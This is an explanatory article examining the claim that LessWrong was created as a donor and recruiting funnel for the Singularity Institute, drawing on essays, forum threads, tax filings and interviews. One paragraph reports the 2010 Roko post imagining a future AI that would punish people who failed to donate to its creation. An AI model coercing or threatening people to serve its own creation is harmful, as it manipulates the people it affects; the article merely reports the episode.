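# The claim that LessWrong was built as a donor funnel for the Singularity Institute

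## What the claim says and who has made it

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky opened in early 2009. He already worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity he had co-founded in 2000 to work on safe advanced AI. Some critics hold that Yudkowsky built the forum, and wrote the long run of essays at its core, mainly to find donors and staff for the institute. The dispute is about the site's purpose and use between 2006 and the mid-2010s, and people can take either side regardless of what they think of the institute's views on AI.

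### The institute, the blog and the forum

RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* quotes the institute's US tax return for 2000, in which the founders said they meant to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "friendly" for an AI whose design makes it benevolent, and tried to work out what such a design would need. The worry behind the project was that a machine able to improve itself might soon surpass people, and that nobody could then correct its goals if they were wrong. The charity became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, but most of the events in question happened before then, so the older name fits them better.

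In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how human judgement goes wrong. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, one of its earliest surviving snapshots lists 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Justin Wolfers. Yudkowsky soon became one of its two main authors. Over the next two years and more, he wrote essays there on cognitive bias, probability, quantum physics, ethics and AI, arranged in series meant to be read in order. The essays are known as the Sequences and together are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*.

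The forum's domain name was registered later, on 10 December 2008. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, but only administrators could post until 5 March, when posting opened to ordinary members. This is why some accounts date the launch to February, while the EA Forum's entry on the site gives early March. Yudkowsky filled it with his Overcoming Bias essays and called it a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The Singularity Institute hosted and maintained it.

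Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences on a blog that somebody else had started, alongside academics with no stake in his charity. LessWrong, the forum he later moved them to, operated under the charity from early on. Critics tend to treat the Sequences and LessWrong as one thing, which matters for the claim because he could have had one reason for writing the essays and another for moving them.

### The critics

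Suspicion about his motives surfaced on LessWrong itself within two years. In November 2010 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, posted *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help*. It described a man she called Jim, who wanted to help shape humanity's future and had blocked LessWrong on his computer as a distraction. Salamon thought this was a mistake. She argued that people can learn sculpture or cooking by trial and error, but they get no such feedback on questions about the long-term future, so they need practice in reasoning. In a footnote she added that donating often does more good than working directly in a field, though she didn't name a charity.

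Under that post, the blogger Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu, asked whether it was reasonable to suspect that Yudkowsky had taken up rationality in order to plead for Friendly AI research. Kruel reasoned that if Yudkowsky thought this research was the most important work anyone could do, he had presumably spent so much time helping strangers think better because doing so served the research. Kruel suspected that "everything he does is a means to an end". Another member replied with a link to an essay in which Yudkowsky gave his own reasons.

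Kruel's inference is weaker than it seems, because anyone with a single overriding goal does everything, in some sense, as a means to it. By the same reasoning, anything Yudkowsky did would count as recruiting. The argument also doesn't specify how the teaching was supposed to help. Readers might send money, apply for a job, do research elsewhere, or just argue about machines more sensibly. Kruel wrote of "supporting" the institute, which could mean most of these. He also concluded that if someone read all of LessWrong, wanted to benefit humanity, and still saw no reason to support the institute, either the reader wasn't intelligent enough to follow it or the site had "failed to convey its most important message".

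A sceptic in the same thread, under Salamon's post, brought up money more directly. They took the forum's two main conclusions to be the danger of AI and the value of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and argued that a reader who accepted both should go and earn enough to pay for them. Someone replied that members might well agree on two beliefs without those being the most useful thing the forum offered. Another member said LessWrong had clinched their break with religion, explained quantum physics intuitively and brought them a few friends. It had also introduced them to cryonics and the Singularity, so even this favourable account shows that AI came up on the forum.

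RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors specialise in debunking, has had a page on LessWrong since 4 May 2010. In the 2021 version, the editors called the site "a key venue" for the institute's recruitment and fundraising. For recruitment, they cited the institute's own list of achievements, in a copy archived in June 2011. For fundraising, they cited *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal in which two donors offered to match gifts until 20 January 2011. That appeal came nearly two years after the forum opened, so it is poor evidence of why it was opened.

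The editors go further in two other places. They write that Yudkowsky considers LessWrong useful insofar as it advances the institute's work. That sentence has an odd footnote, discussed below. They also say that the community stresses rationality "in order to attract those who might otherwise be skeptical of apocalyptic AI".

Some of the article's own details fit poorly with this. Just before the remark about attracting sceptics, the editors report that most of LessWrong's first users came from circles already interested in transhumanism, including Overcoming Bias and two older mailing lists, and so needed little persuading. To illustrate the "key venue" point, the editors also mention that the most popular post in the forum's history was an assessment of the institute by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to RationalWiki, GiveWell concluded in 2012 that donations to the institute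 would work against its stated goals. The post's popularity shows how much of the forum's attention the institute took up, but it is hard to square with the claim that the site existed to bring in donations. RationalWiki's editors don't quite allege fraud, either. They note that "some critics" have hinted at deception, and answer that the essays are useful regardless.

They base the remark about attracting sceptics on a July 2012 *New York Observer* feature by Nitasha Tiku. Tiku wrote that by branding themselves "rationalists" the LessWrong crowd had made it much harder to dismiss them as a doomsday cult. She also reported that Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, admitted it had learned to hide some of its more radical ideas. This is a complaint about presentation, and it could be true even if nobody had donated.

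A similar idea appeared in fiction around the time of Kruel's comment. In Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010), a character promotes his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, as the number one site for rational thinking about the future. The novel also features a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which persuades a billionaire to hand over his fortune and spends it on inflated salaries. The satire does not prove anything about LessWrong, but it suggests that by 2010 at least one outsider associated rationality blogging with begging rich people for money.

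The economist James Miller, who had given money to the institute, made a friendly version of the claim in 2017 and saw nothing scandalous in it. He wrote that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong to promote rationality and in part to persuade people to give to charity in a considered way, hoping, correctly, that some of the gifts would go to his own organisation.

More recent criticism of Silicon Valley describes the rich as using the rationalists, whereas the funnel claim is that a small charity used a forum to reach people with money. In *Silicon Valley's Visions of Growth, Singularity, and the End of the World*, a talk based on his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, Becker argues that technology money "has poured into subcultures such as effective altruism and rationalism" to provide "intellectual ballast" for billionaires' ideas about the future. Both could be true, since a charity looking for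 patrons may find some who want a philosophy, but evidence that billionaires paid for rationalism would not show why Yudkowsky started a forum in 2009.

### Three readings of the claim

Critics make different versions of this accusation, and much of the dispute comes from people defending a mild version and attacking a strong one.

On the *one-purpose reading*, which is Miller's view, recruiting for the institute was one of several aims of LessWrong. Establishing this would take only one statement from the time in which Yudkowsky says he hoped the forum would bring in donors or colleagues. Refuting it would require showing that the institute's needs played no part in the decision to build the site, which would be surprising because the institute hosted it.

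On the *main-purpose reading*, recruiting was the chief aim, and nobody would have built LessWrong without it. A list of motives cannot settle this, because it does not show what would have happened if the recruiting motive had been absent. Supporting the reading would take evidence that recruiting had priority, such as a plan that justified the forum's cost by the donations or hires it would bring, or a decision to drop whatever failed to produce supporters. The reading would be doubtful if Yudkowsky had another sufficient reason for the project, or if the institute kept putting serious effort into readers who were never going to help it.

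On the *sole-purpose reading*, recruiting was the only real aim and the talk of rationality was a cover. Private remarks that the teaching did not matter would support this reading, as would a pattern of setting the teaching aside whenever it interfered with a fundraising appeal. This is also the easiest of the three readings to weaken, because extensive work on rationality with no prospect of benefit to the institute counts against it, as does tolerance of criticism that might scare off donors.

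Concealment is a separate charge from recruitment, because a charity can recruit openly through a forum, and it can also keep quiet about a minor motive. Only the sole-purpose reading necessarily involves concealment, since it treats the forum's stated purpose as a cover. Proving concealment requires comparing what the institute's leaders told readers with what they told each other or their donors. Starting newcomers on the least strange ideas is ordinary salesmanship, and some people will dislike it, but it doesn't mislead newcomers about who runs the site and why.

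"Recruit" is also ambiguous, since it can mean gaining donors, staff or sympathisers. Donors give money and staff give their working time, but sympathisers share the institute's worries and may give neither. A student who reads the Sequences, starts to fear AI and becomes a schoolteacher has brought the institute no income or labour. A forum could produce thousands of such people and very few donors. It could also attract two or three gifted researchers, who might matter more to a small institute than any number of modest gifts. If the founders wanted researchers above all, LessWrong could fairly be called a recruiting tool but not a donor funnel.

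Finally, people argue about intention, use and effect as if each proved the others. The relevant intention is the one Yudkowsky had between 2006 and 2009. What the institute's staff posted afterwards shows how they used the forum, but doesn't prove why it was built, because an organisation short of money will appeal to any audience it has, including one it gathered for other reasons. Donations don't prove intention either, since readers may have given without anyone having planned for it. Nor would a lack of donations clear the founders, since a plan to raise money could have failed.

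### A shortened quotation

A footnote in RationalWiki shows how easily a remark about one of these things can be used as evidence about another. RationalWiki states that Yudkowsky considers LessWrong useful insofar as it advances the institute's work, and the footnote supports this with a link and part of a sentence: "important and interesting in proportion to how much it helps construct a Friendly AI".

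A LessWrong member once quoted more of that sentence in a forum discussion. The member also attributed it to Yudkowsky and treated it as an admission, a reason to judge his output in light of his goals, but called his writings on rationality mostly admirable. In the longer version, Yudkowsky is describing how he rates "an LW post". Right after Friendly AI he names another measure, "how much it gets people to participate in the human project", and then this quotation breaks off too. The words "where I think", near the start of his sentence, sound like the first half of a contrast with what somebody else thinks, but neither version includes a second half.

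Cutting the second measure makes Friendly AI look like Yudkowsky's only yardstick, and RationalWiki presents it that way with "insofar as". Its paraphrase also has him rating the whole site, when he was rating individual posts, and replaces building a Friendly AI with the institute's work. Those are nearly the same only if you assume that the AI would be built at the institute. Neither version of the quotation mentions donations or hiring. The remark also describes how he judged posts on a forum that already existed, so it is weak evidence of why he created it.

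Even with the missing words restored, the remark gives some support to the one-purpose reading, at least if helping to build a Friendly AI included helping the institute. Friendly AI still comes first, and "the human project" is vague enough to include nearly anything, quite possibly work on AI. A founder who measures posts on a rationality forum by what they contribute to his charity's central goal did not think of the forum and the goal as separate concerns. A critic would need other evidence to claim anything stronger.

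## What Yudkowsky and the institute's leaders said the site was for

Before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky made a statement that supports the critics much better than the shortened quotation does. On 9 February 2009, a little over three weeks before ordinary members could post on the new forum, he told readers of Overcoming Bias that there were "many ulterior motives" behind his part in both sites. One of the simpler ones was to "produce rationalists" first and then "try to recruit some of them". By rationalists he meant people who decide by arithmetic even when the answer goes against their feelings.

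That is enough to establish that recruitment was one purpose of the site, since he named it as a motive himself before the launch. The rest of the essay is harder to interpret, because he spent most of it explaining why he had to keep the recruiting small.

### The February essays

Two days earlier, on 7 February, he had written about what his interest in rationality was for. In an older essay he had argued that people learn to reason well only when they care about something more than their own habits of thought. He now said he had deliberately left his own cause out of that essay to protect its integrity. He wanted to protect human values and the chance of a future far better than the past, and he valued AI as a means, because he thought a correctly designed one was the safest way to get there. Nobody knew how to design one, so the work also called for ordinary human reasoning, and he described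 this as "the purpose of my art".

That explains why Yudkowsky practised rationality, but not why he taught it to strangers. He didn't mention supporters or money there, but he discussed both on 9 February.

Yudkowsky held that someone who writes about rationality to recruit for a cause can't talk about the cause too much, or the writing about rationality will fail. He admitted that he had broken this rule for months by filling Overcoming Bias with posts about the Singularity, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. At his request, LessWrong would open with a two-month ban on Friendly AI and related subjects to restore the balance. He also counted AI, like quantum mechanics, among the subjects that "tend to drive people crazy", and he feared that without the ban a forum meant for a general audience would narrow to one topic and disappear.

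Yudkowsky took the new approach because he had tried for years to start a movement directly around the Singularity, and "it just wasn't getting traction". Rationality was already widely respected, and he thought the New Atheists had helped prepare people to hear about it. He was a little suspicious of this reasoning, since swapping a hard problem for an easy one can be a way of running away.

The passage closest to fundraising is about a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen. The lawyer could do more good by working that hour at the firm and donating the pay, which would hire five people to serve. But Yudkowsky pointed out that helping in person keeps people involved, and the lawyer is more likely to give real money later. AI research had almost nothing for outsiders to do, while supporters of a campaign for rationality could hand out flyers, write to newspapers or start a magazine.

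He then worked backwards from a finished AI to show how a flyer might lead to it. Before anyone can switch on a Friendly AI, someone must program and teach it, which requires a theory and theorists to develop it. The project therefore needs to find mathematically gifted people who understand on a gut level that minds are natural mechanisms, and it needs "a regular flow of funding" to support them. It must first gain some traction, and the flyers may help with that.

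This is the closest Yudkowsky came to describing a funnel, and it does mention money. But he was explaining a morale problem, not presenting a business plan for LessWrong. He reasoned that people handing out flyers for rationality should be even more enthusiastic if they learn that the flyers might also help a Friendly AI project, since that is a pure bonus. In practice, he thought, the distant goal made handing out flyers less fun, so the campaign for rationality had to be worth doing in itself. A critic can fairly reply that this is still a reason to keep quiet about the Friendly AI project, and that keeping quiet serves the project.

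Yudkowsky wrote that Friendly AI would be one rationalist cause among several, and that discussing it sometimes on the forum would be enough to recruit a fraction of the members. "Anything more would poison the community", he wrote. Members who steered every conversation towards their favourite cause could expect downvotes. He said recruiters had to care about the community "for its own sake" and accept that some of the people it trained would never join the cause.

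A reader objected that nobody can maximise two things at once, so any move towards the ulterior goal must set back the overt one. Someone answered, in effect, that this is true of perfect reasoners, but that imperfect ones may do worse by aiming directly at what they want. The objection still has some force where the two aims conflict. Yudkowsky had a rule for one such conflict, over which topics to discuss, but he didn't discuss what should happen if, for example, an honest post threatened a donation.

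He also wrote that if there were no problem of Friendly AI, he would probably be "devoting more or less my entire life to cultivating human rationality", and would have started years before. This is weak evidence against the main-purpose reading. If true, it means he had a sufficient reason for the project without the institute, but he was describing a life he hadn't led, he risked nothing by saying it, and nobody can check it. By his own account, he put off the rationality work until the direct appeal had failed. His admission of ulterior motives deserves more trust, because his critics could use it against him.

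### Writing under the ban

On 12 March 2009, a week after posting opened to everyone, Yudkowsky published *Raising the Sanity Waterline*. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. The bad air was the low general level of reasoning, the "waterline" of the title, and it would remain after someone threw out the bird. He asked readers what a course could teach, without mentioning religion or hinting at it, that would lead students to lose their faith. They were to imagine a survey five years later that compared how many students had lost their faith with the number in a control group.

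Yudkowsky answered with a list of topics from the Sequences, including the rules of evidence, the pressure to conform and the view that nothing mental is fundamental. He guessed that a quick introduction to nearly all of them would fit into one undergraduate course. He argued that if people's general level of rationality rose far enough, they would give up religion without anyone having attacked it. Even if Richard Dawkins and his allies won completely, he wrote, the real work of rationalists would be "only just beginning".

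The essay is weak evidence that the site had a separate purpose. He mentioned neither AI nor the institute in it, but his own ban on the subject was in force. The syllabus also overlaps with the February chain, in which the institute needed recruits who had grasped that minds are natural mechanisms. A hostile reader could even take the thought experiment as a recipe for teaching something general and letting people reach the conclusion you care about without ever mentioning it. The same lessons would serve either purpose, so their content can't show which one he had in mind.

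Some members did take the waterline seriously as a goal. In March 2013, in the discussion under *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline*, one found it a bit depressing that four years had brought so little progress. Another didn't know how anyone would measure progress, but suggested tracking how often horoscopes and homeopathy appeared in the press and how much people spent on them, then pointed out that new follies would soon replace the old ones on the list.

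Yudkowsky's next statement of purpose came on 29 March, also during the ban. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he described "a not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong. He argued that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when people reason better, because seeing the case for them takes a little more thought than usual. He presented his own institute as an extreme case, and said that after years of getting nowhere he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". He meant that to get the institute's work done, he first had to produce people able to see the point of it.

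The current text of that passage names MIRI, but Yudkowsky can't have written that in 2009, because the institute only took the name in 2013. In *The Craft and the Community*, his summary of the March and April essays, he wrote just "my own work". Someone who quoted the passage in 2013 put "Singularity Institute" in square brackets, which usually mark a substitution. The original probably didn't name the institute, which would be consistent with the ban. A newcomer could have learned from it that the founder had a project that needed rationalists, but might have had to look elsewhere to find out which project.

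Yudkowsky spends most of the essay making a proposal to other causes. Each would teach its supporters a little rationality, share materials with the rest, and accept losing some of the people it trained to other causes, since it would gain some of theirs. They would also stop arguing over which cause mattered most, except in places set aside for that. He defended this truce partly by arguing that people keep separate mental accounts for separate good deeds, so hearing about a second charity may increase the total they give.

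He told a story here about the incoming president of "a certain organization", which had had little success telling people that supporting it was the best thing anyone could do. The X-Prize Foundation, meanwhile, was doing very well by offering rich individuals "a cool thing" to do. Yudkowsky named neither the president nor the organisation, but the description fits the Singularity Institute, and the president may well have been Michael Vassar. So Yudkowsky was thinking about how to approach wealthy donors within a month of the forum's opening, although he offered the lesson to every cause.

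Other causes mostly didn't take up the invitation. In a later comment thread, a member observed that many individuals on LessWrong had outside interests, but that the institute was the only organised cause there, even though Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that others were welcome. Someone soon spoke up for Wikimedia. Yudkowsky's invitation may still have been sincere, but the lack of response left the institute as the main group in a position to collect donations.

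His other essays that spring offer evidence both for and against the claim. In one he told readers that donating money earned in their profession does far more good than volunteering unskilled hours, advice that suited a research charity with no jobs for volunteers. In another he asked how anyone could tell whether training in rationality worked. He wanted experiments that could be run on a hundred students, and tests that an organisation could rely on even when people had strong reasons to cheat. He would have had little need for such tests if the teaching had been only a cover for fundraising.

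### Later accounts

The institute also described the forum in its US tax return for 2009, which is quoted in RationalWiki's *LessWrong*. It presented the site as an introduction to biases and rationality relevant to "careful thinking about optimal philanthropy" and to problems that people must solve before they can build a safe AI. Charities have good reason to tie their spending to their mission in a tax return, so some stress on AI is to be expected. The mention of philanthropy is more interesting. Optimal philanthropy means working out where a gift does the most good, and one member later said the institute presented itself as the charity with the highest return on an extra dollar.

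In 2011 the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky. Baez had followed his work and thought AI was his main concern, but after reading LessWrong he got the feeling that Yudkowsky was trying to start a community of people who wanted to improve their own reasoning. He asked what Yudkowsky's goals were now. Yudkowsky answered that they were "the same as ever". He wanted intelligent life of human origin to survive and keep its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to achieve this.

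Yudkowsky said he had spent a few years failing to get other people involved before he realised that he needed to go back and explain the basics. He said that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a problem whether it affects a thousand people or a million. Since he began explaining, he said, the institute "has been growing at a better clip and attracting more interesting people".

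In this account, the lessons are meant to change which cause the listener prefers. This remark also fits the donor version of the claim best, since a charity for kittens competes for donations but hardly for mathematicians. Yudkowsky had described the same failure and the same change of course in his February 2009 essay, before the forum had produced any results. That largely removes the suspicion that, speaking two years after the launch, he was remembering whatever had worked as something he had planned. Checking whether the institute really grew faster would require its accounts.

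Yudkowsky also told Baez that he intended to write a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year, and then turn to the decision theory of self-modifying systems "and never look back". At least by then, he saw teaching rationality as a stage on the way to other work.

The most strategic account is a 2013 LessWrong comment, apparently by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Luke Muehlhauser*. The commenter called the focus on rationality "quite purposeful" and said the institute had written about advanced technology but hadn't found or produced enough people who could think sensibly about the future that way. Yudkowsky had therefore switched to building a community around good thinking. According to the comment, once he had gathered a mass of people who could see how easily a future might lose what humans value,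 the institute "started pushing on AI again".

The other member in this exchange had found the institute through its website in 2005 and had doubted that it needed another way to recruit people. They now conceded that the rationality work had done much better at "bringing in good people". The commenter replied that the AI writings had also brought in some useful people, and named a few, but said there hadn't been enough of them.

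This comment supports the main-purpose reading better than any other statement from the institute's side. It presents the community as something built after a first round of AI advocacy that made a second round possible. But the commenter also said that events on the institute's board between 2007 and 2010 had happened before his time, and he relied on the essay of 29 March, which he quoted, for Yudkowsky's reasons. The comment is therefore better evidence of how the leadership understood the strategy in 2013 than of what Yudkowsky wanted in 2009. It is also entirely about people, and neither participant mentioned donations.

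Some recorded motives have nothing to do with recruits. According to one account of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book edition of the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote the essays because of difficulties in his work on AI theory and his own philosophical mistakes. In February 2009, he said he had written his run of Singularity posts because the material had been "building up painfully" in his head for years, and that he was relieved to get it out.

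### Was the motive hidden?

The concealment charge draws on an admission Vassar reportedly made to the *New York Observer*, but that admission was about playing down radical ideas, not about the forum's purpose.

LessWrong members disagreed about how far to trust the article. One called it tabloid gossip and complained that the reporter had come to a private party without saying who she was. Another was impressed that almost nothing in it was false. Some of the sharpest complaints were that Yudkowsky was too candid. A donor thought he spoke too freely about his private life for the institute's public face, and that this would drive away supporters. Another member advised keeping the alienating ideas private for the sake of the important ones. These critics wanted more of what Vassar described, and thought the leadership did it badly.

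Vassar was also open about the Singularity. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* describes him hosting a summit on it as the institute's president, and attending a reception where the guests talked about immortality and superhuman intelligence.

Readers of Overcoming Bias on 9 February 2009 knew about the recruiting motive. One newcomer protested that they had come for the AI posts and wanted them back. Another reader told Yudkowsky that he needed to recruit only one billionaire and had probably already done enough to get one.

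People who arrived later were less likely to hear of the motive published in the February essay, which for them was one old post among hundreds. In 2023, a LessWrong user called bc4026bd4aaa5b7fe looked back for "something of a mission statement" and chose the waterline essay, in which Yudkowsky doesn't mention AI.

Still, people who asked could find out. The link Kruel received in 2010 led to the essay of 29 March, with its "not-so-hidden agenda", and Baez got a direct answer when he asked directly. Nobody took either opportunity to protect the talk of rationality, as they might have if it had been a cover.

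The ban supports the critics' case more strongly. For the forum's first two months, Yudkowsky barred discussion of his main cause, though he had said he would recruit from the forum, and one of his reasons was that he wanted a more general audience. RationalWiki's claim that the community stressed rationality to attract people who might be sceptical about AI is therefore close to his own account. The claim would be wrong only if it meant that he kept the tactic secret, because he announced it in advance and the announcement is still in LessWrong's archive.

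## Who ran the site and what it asked of its readers

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute asked LessWrong's readers for money and reminded them that it maintained the site with help from Trike Apps, a software company. The institute's salaried staff had also written much of the core content. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, lists Matthew Fallshaw of Trike as a director by 2014.

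### The institute's hand in it

The institute was paying Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), LessWrong member Brandon Reinhart examined the institute's tax returns to decide whether to donate. He found that it had supported Yudkowsky with research grants until 2005 and had paid him a salary from 2006, the year Overcoming Bias began. The blog was Hanson's, but Yudkowsky was on the institute's payroll while he wrote the Sequences. Reinhart listed the completion of the Sequences and the founding of LessWrong among the institute's milestones for 2009, along with a conference in New York and a new programme for visiting researchers.

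A small charity is unlikely to pay its best-known researcher to write essays for two years unless its leaders think the essays help it. The tax returns don't show what kind of help they expected. A figure for the cost of LessWrong would have let a critic compare it with whatever the institute hoped to get back. Reinhart could see that programme spending covered things like the conference and the visiting researchers, but wanted a more detailed breakdown.

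Critics can also point to the language the institute used with tax officials and donors. Its 2009 tax return said that LessWrong prepared people to think about "optimal philanthropy". A year later, Michael Anissimov used the same phrase on the institute's blog to open a donation appeal, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, and presented the institute as an extraordinary chance to practise such philanthropy.

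This is the best support in the records for calling LessWrong a donor funnel. But the institute wrote both texts after the site had opened. People who learn to compare charities can also compare the institute with others, as GiveWell did in the assessment that became the forum's most popular post.

If RationalWiki's editors reported the institute's 2011 list of achievements fairly, the institute also advertised the forum as a source of recruits. Some of its other outreach had little to do with essays on bias. In February 2011 its representatives discussed their activities, including "evangelism", with GiveWell (2011). To show that outsiders took the ideas seriously, they said that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had gone around the Bay Area for several days looking for a good rebuttal, found none and become a donor, and that Google had hired a friend of the community for its general AI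 team. GiveWell's interviewer replied that few of the institute's achievements seemed impressive.

Yudkowsky also controlled what stayed on the site. RationalWiki's *LessWrong* reports that in July 2010 a leading contributor known as Roko speculated that a future Friendly AI might punish people who had understood the importance of donating towards its creation but hadn't given all they could. Some readers had nightmares about being tortured for not giving enough to the institute. Yudkowsky deleted the post with all its comments and tried to stop further discussion. In doing so, he removed the most frightening argument for donating that any member had come up with. That counts only slightly against the claim that the site existed solely to bring in donors, because his stated worry was that such posts might give a superintelligence a motive for blackmail, and the post embarrassed the charity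 anyway.

### What the appeals asked for

Late in 2009, when the forum was less than a year old, the institute used it to advertise for Visiting Fellows. Fellows ranged from undergraduates to researchers with doctorates, and they came for two or three months to work on the foundations of AI and related topics. The programme cost the institute money, so anyone who thinks the forum existed to raise funds has to explain why the institute also used it to find people to spend money on.

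In the Tallinn-Evans challenge of December 2010, Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile applications startup, promised to match every gift made by 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. Anissimov had written the appeal for the institute's blog, and he mentioned research, a conference and a book on rationality, but not LessWrong. Kaj Sotala, who had been a Visiting Fellow that year, copied it to the forum and added that the institute was finally starting to produce papers and that readers should give it money to keep doing so.

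One member replied that they had just donated $2,700, the whole balance of their bank account. Another asked whether it was rational to give away all your savings, and what would happen in an emergency. The donor had a secure job, other savings in stocks and bonds, and relatives who would help. Members then argued about an imaginary John, who has a steady income and an overdraft but nothing else to fall back on. One assumed a 3 per cent chance that John would lose his job and calculated that he should still donate. Someone answered that the result depended entirely on how bad you considered eviction and ruined credit to be, and that most people would rate them far worse than the calculation had. Another asked whether John would let a child die to protect his credit rating. Yet another member thought it irrational to risk much of your future income for the institute or for the poor, because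 "altruists need to look out for themselves".

The discussion under this request for money included several screens of advice to build up an emergency fund first, which nobody who wanted only to bring in gifts before 20 January would have welcomed. The same thread also shows how much pressure donors could feel from the forum's ideas. When someone mentioned having given a small amount, another member remarked that, by the reasoning popular on the site, you should give your entire charity budget to the best charity, so the right gift was either nothing or that whole budget. A third said they were uncomfortable seeing a donor answered like that.

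Others joked about it. LessWrong members award one another points, called karma, and they gave many to people who announced donations. One member calculated an exchange rate of $32 a point. Another said the institute had "succeeded in monetizing Less Wrong by selling karma points", and couldn't decide whether this was an accident or genius.

The following summer, the institute made another offer to match gifts up to $125,000, until the end of August 2011. This time a reader challenged the pitch. The institute had called its first rationality camp wildly successful, but the reader had seen no evidence for this beyond the institute's own word and a few personal reports, and asked how anyone would know if the camp had failed. The December 2012 appeal, which offered matching up to $115,000, was the one in which the institute pointed out that it maintained the site.

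Members also raised money without being asked. In January 2011 one of them posted instructions for donating $100 to the institute "for free". Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and had never given to it before he started on the tax returns, ended by urging donors to explain on LessWrong why they had donated, so that others would see they weren't acting alone. By then the forum was a good place to ask for money, and both the institute and its admirers used it that way, but this is only weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had in mind two years earlier.

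### What else readers found there

Most of what a new reader met was about reasoning. The 2015 book edition of the Sequences has six parts, and none is devoted to AI, although the third, on minds and goals, returns to it often. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary of the fifth part, describes its subject as whatever people care about, from morality to food and friendship, although a part about values might sound like a way to bring in Friendly AI. Going by titles and topics, roughly a tenth of the book's essays are mainly about AI, including Yudkowsky's account of his early mistakes in the field.

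The proportion on the blog was higher, because the book leaves out much of what he wrote about AI in late 2008, a run of posts for which he apologised to readers before the forum opened. Counting titles can also miss relevant essays. *The Craft and the Community* collects 22 of his essays from the forum's first two months, and none has AI or the institute in its title, but one of them is the essay with the "not-so-hidden agenda".

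Two more of the 22 are about giving. In "Money: The Unit of Caring", Yudkowsky returned to the lawyer in the soup kitchen and concluded more bluntly that people who care about a cause should expect to pay for it, because money is how a society directs effort to one thing over another. In "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately", he distinguished the warm feeling a donor gets from the good the gift does, which he counted in "utilons", or units of value, and argued that few gifts are the best way to get both. He advised readers to get the warm feeling at little expense, by helping somebody in person, and then to calculate coldly which charity would do the most good with the rest of their money.

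Both arguments apply to any charity, and he made them while his ban on discussing AI was in force. But they suited his own charity unusually well. It had no grateful beneficiaries to show donors, so it would usually lose out when people gave for the warm feeling, and could hope to attract donations only if they calculated how much good their money would do. The essays could therefore help prepare readers for the appeals that followed. They could equally help prepare readers to give to malaria nets, and a couple of essays on charity among several hundred is a small share for a site supposedly devoted mainly to fundraising.

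### Handing the community over

In 2012 the institute moved its rationality teaching into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran retreats and camps. *The Singularity Wars*, posted on LessWrong a few months later in 2013, reported that since 2008 much of the institute's energy, and Yudkowsky's in particular, had gone into the forum and into rationality. The post described this as a tactic for bringing in "smart, committed new researchers and organizers" and did not include donors among the people it was meant to attract.

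The institute's spending fell by nearly half, from $1.31 million in 2012 to $702,000 in 2013, according to ProPublica. CFAR's departure accounts for only part of the drop, because the institute's expensive annual conference had gone too. Income from services, which Reinhart had traced to the conference, fell from $295,000 to about $1,200 in the same year. The drop in spending therefore doesn't show that rationality training had taken up half the budget.

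By October 2013 the leaders of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, wanted to hand off more of its community work. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had doubts about their strategy. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky described the strategy as gathering people who could work out the theoretical problems of Friendly AI and finding enough money to fund them. MIRI's tactics were to run research workshops and pass "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible. Muehlhauser said MIRI had spent most of its history on things like community-building and rationality training, which other groups were now doing.

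Karnofsky suggested that MIRI had two goals, to do useful work and to attract the right community. Yudkowsky answered "I guess so" and explained that he was trying to gather people who would do research themselves, more than people who would influence others. This fits the order he had set out in February 2009, with rationalists first and recruits later. MIRI's leaders stopped doing the general work once they thought they could pursue the research directly, which gives the main-purpose reading some support. But they were passing that work to a friendly organisation, and they didn't suggest that it had been pointless except as a source of recruits.

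Nobody took the same care of the forum. Yudkowsky mostly stopped posting there after 2013 because, according to RationalWiki, it wasn't fun any more. Many other regulars left for their own blogs. By 2015 Scott Alexander, one of the best-known writers to come out of LessWrong, was comparing those who remained to restless ghosts haunting an abandoned place. This neglect suggests that MIRI no longer depended on the site for donors.

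Anna Salamon, by then at CFAR, helped start what the *Timeline of the rationality community* calls the "LessWrong revival". A new team within CFAR rebuilt the site and relaunched it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, although some accounts give 2018. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and began working on other projects too. It later left CFAR's legal umbrella, as it explained in a funding application, and became a separate charity.

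### Who pays for it now

For some years Lightcone could rely on large funders. In *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The grant came under a programme for growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for the forum largely because of the people it might bring into a cause, but it was not the Singularity Institute, and it made this grant fourteen years after the launch.

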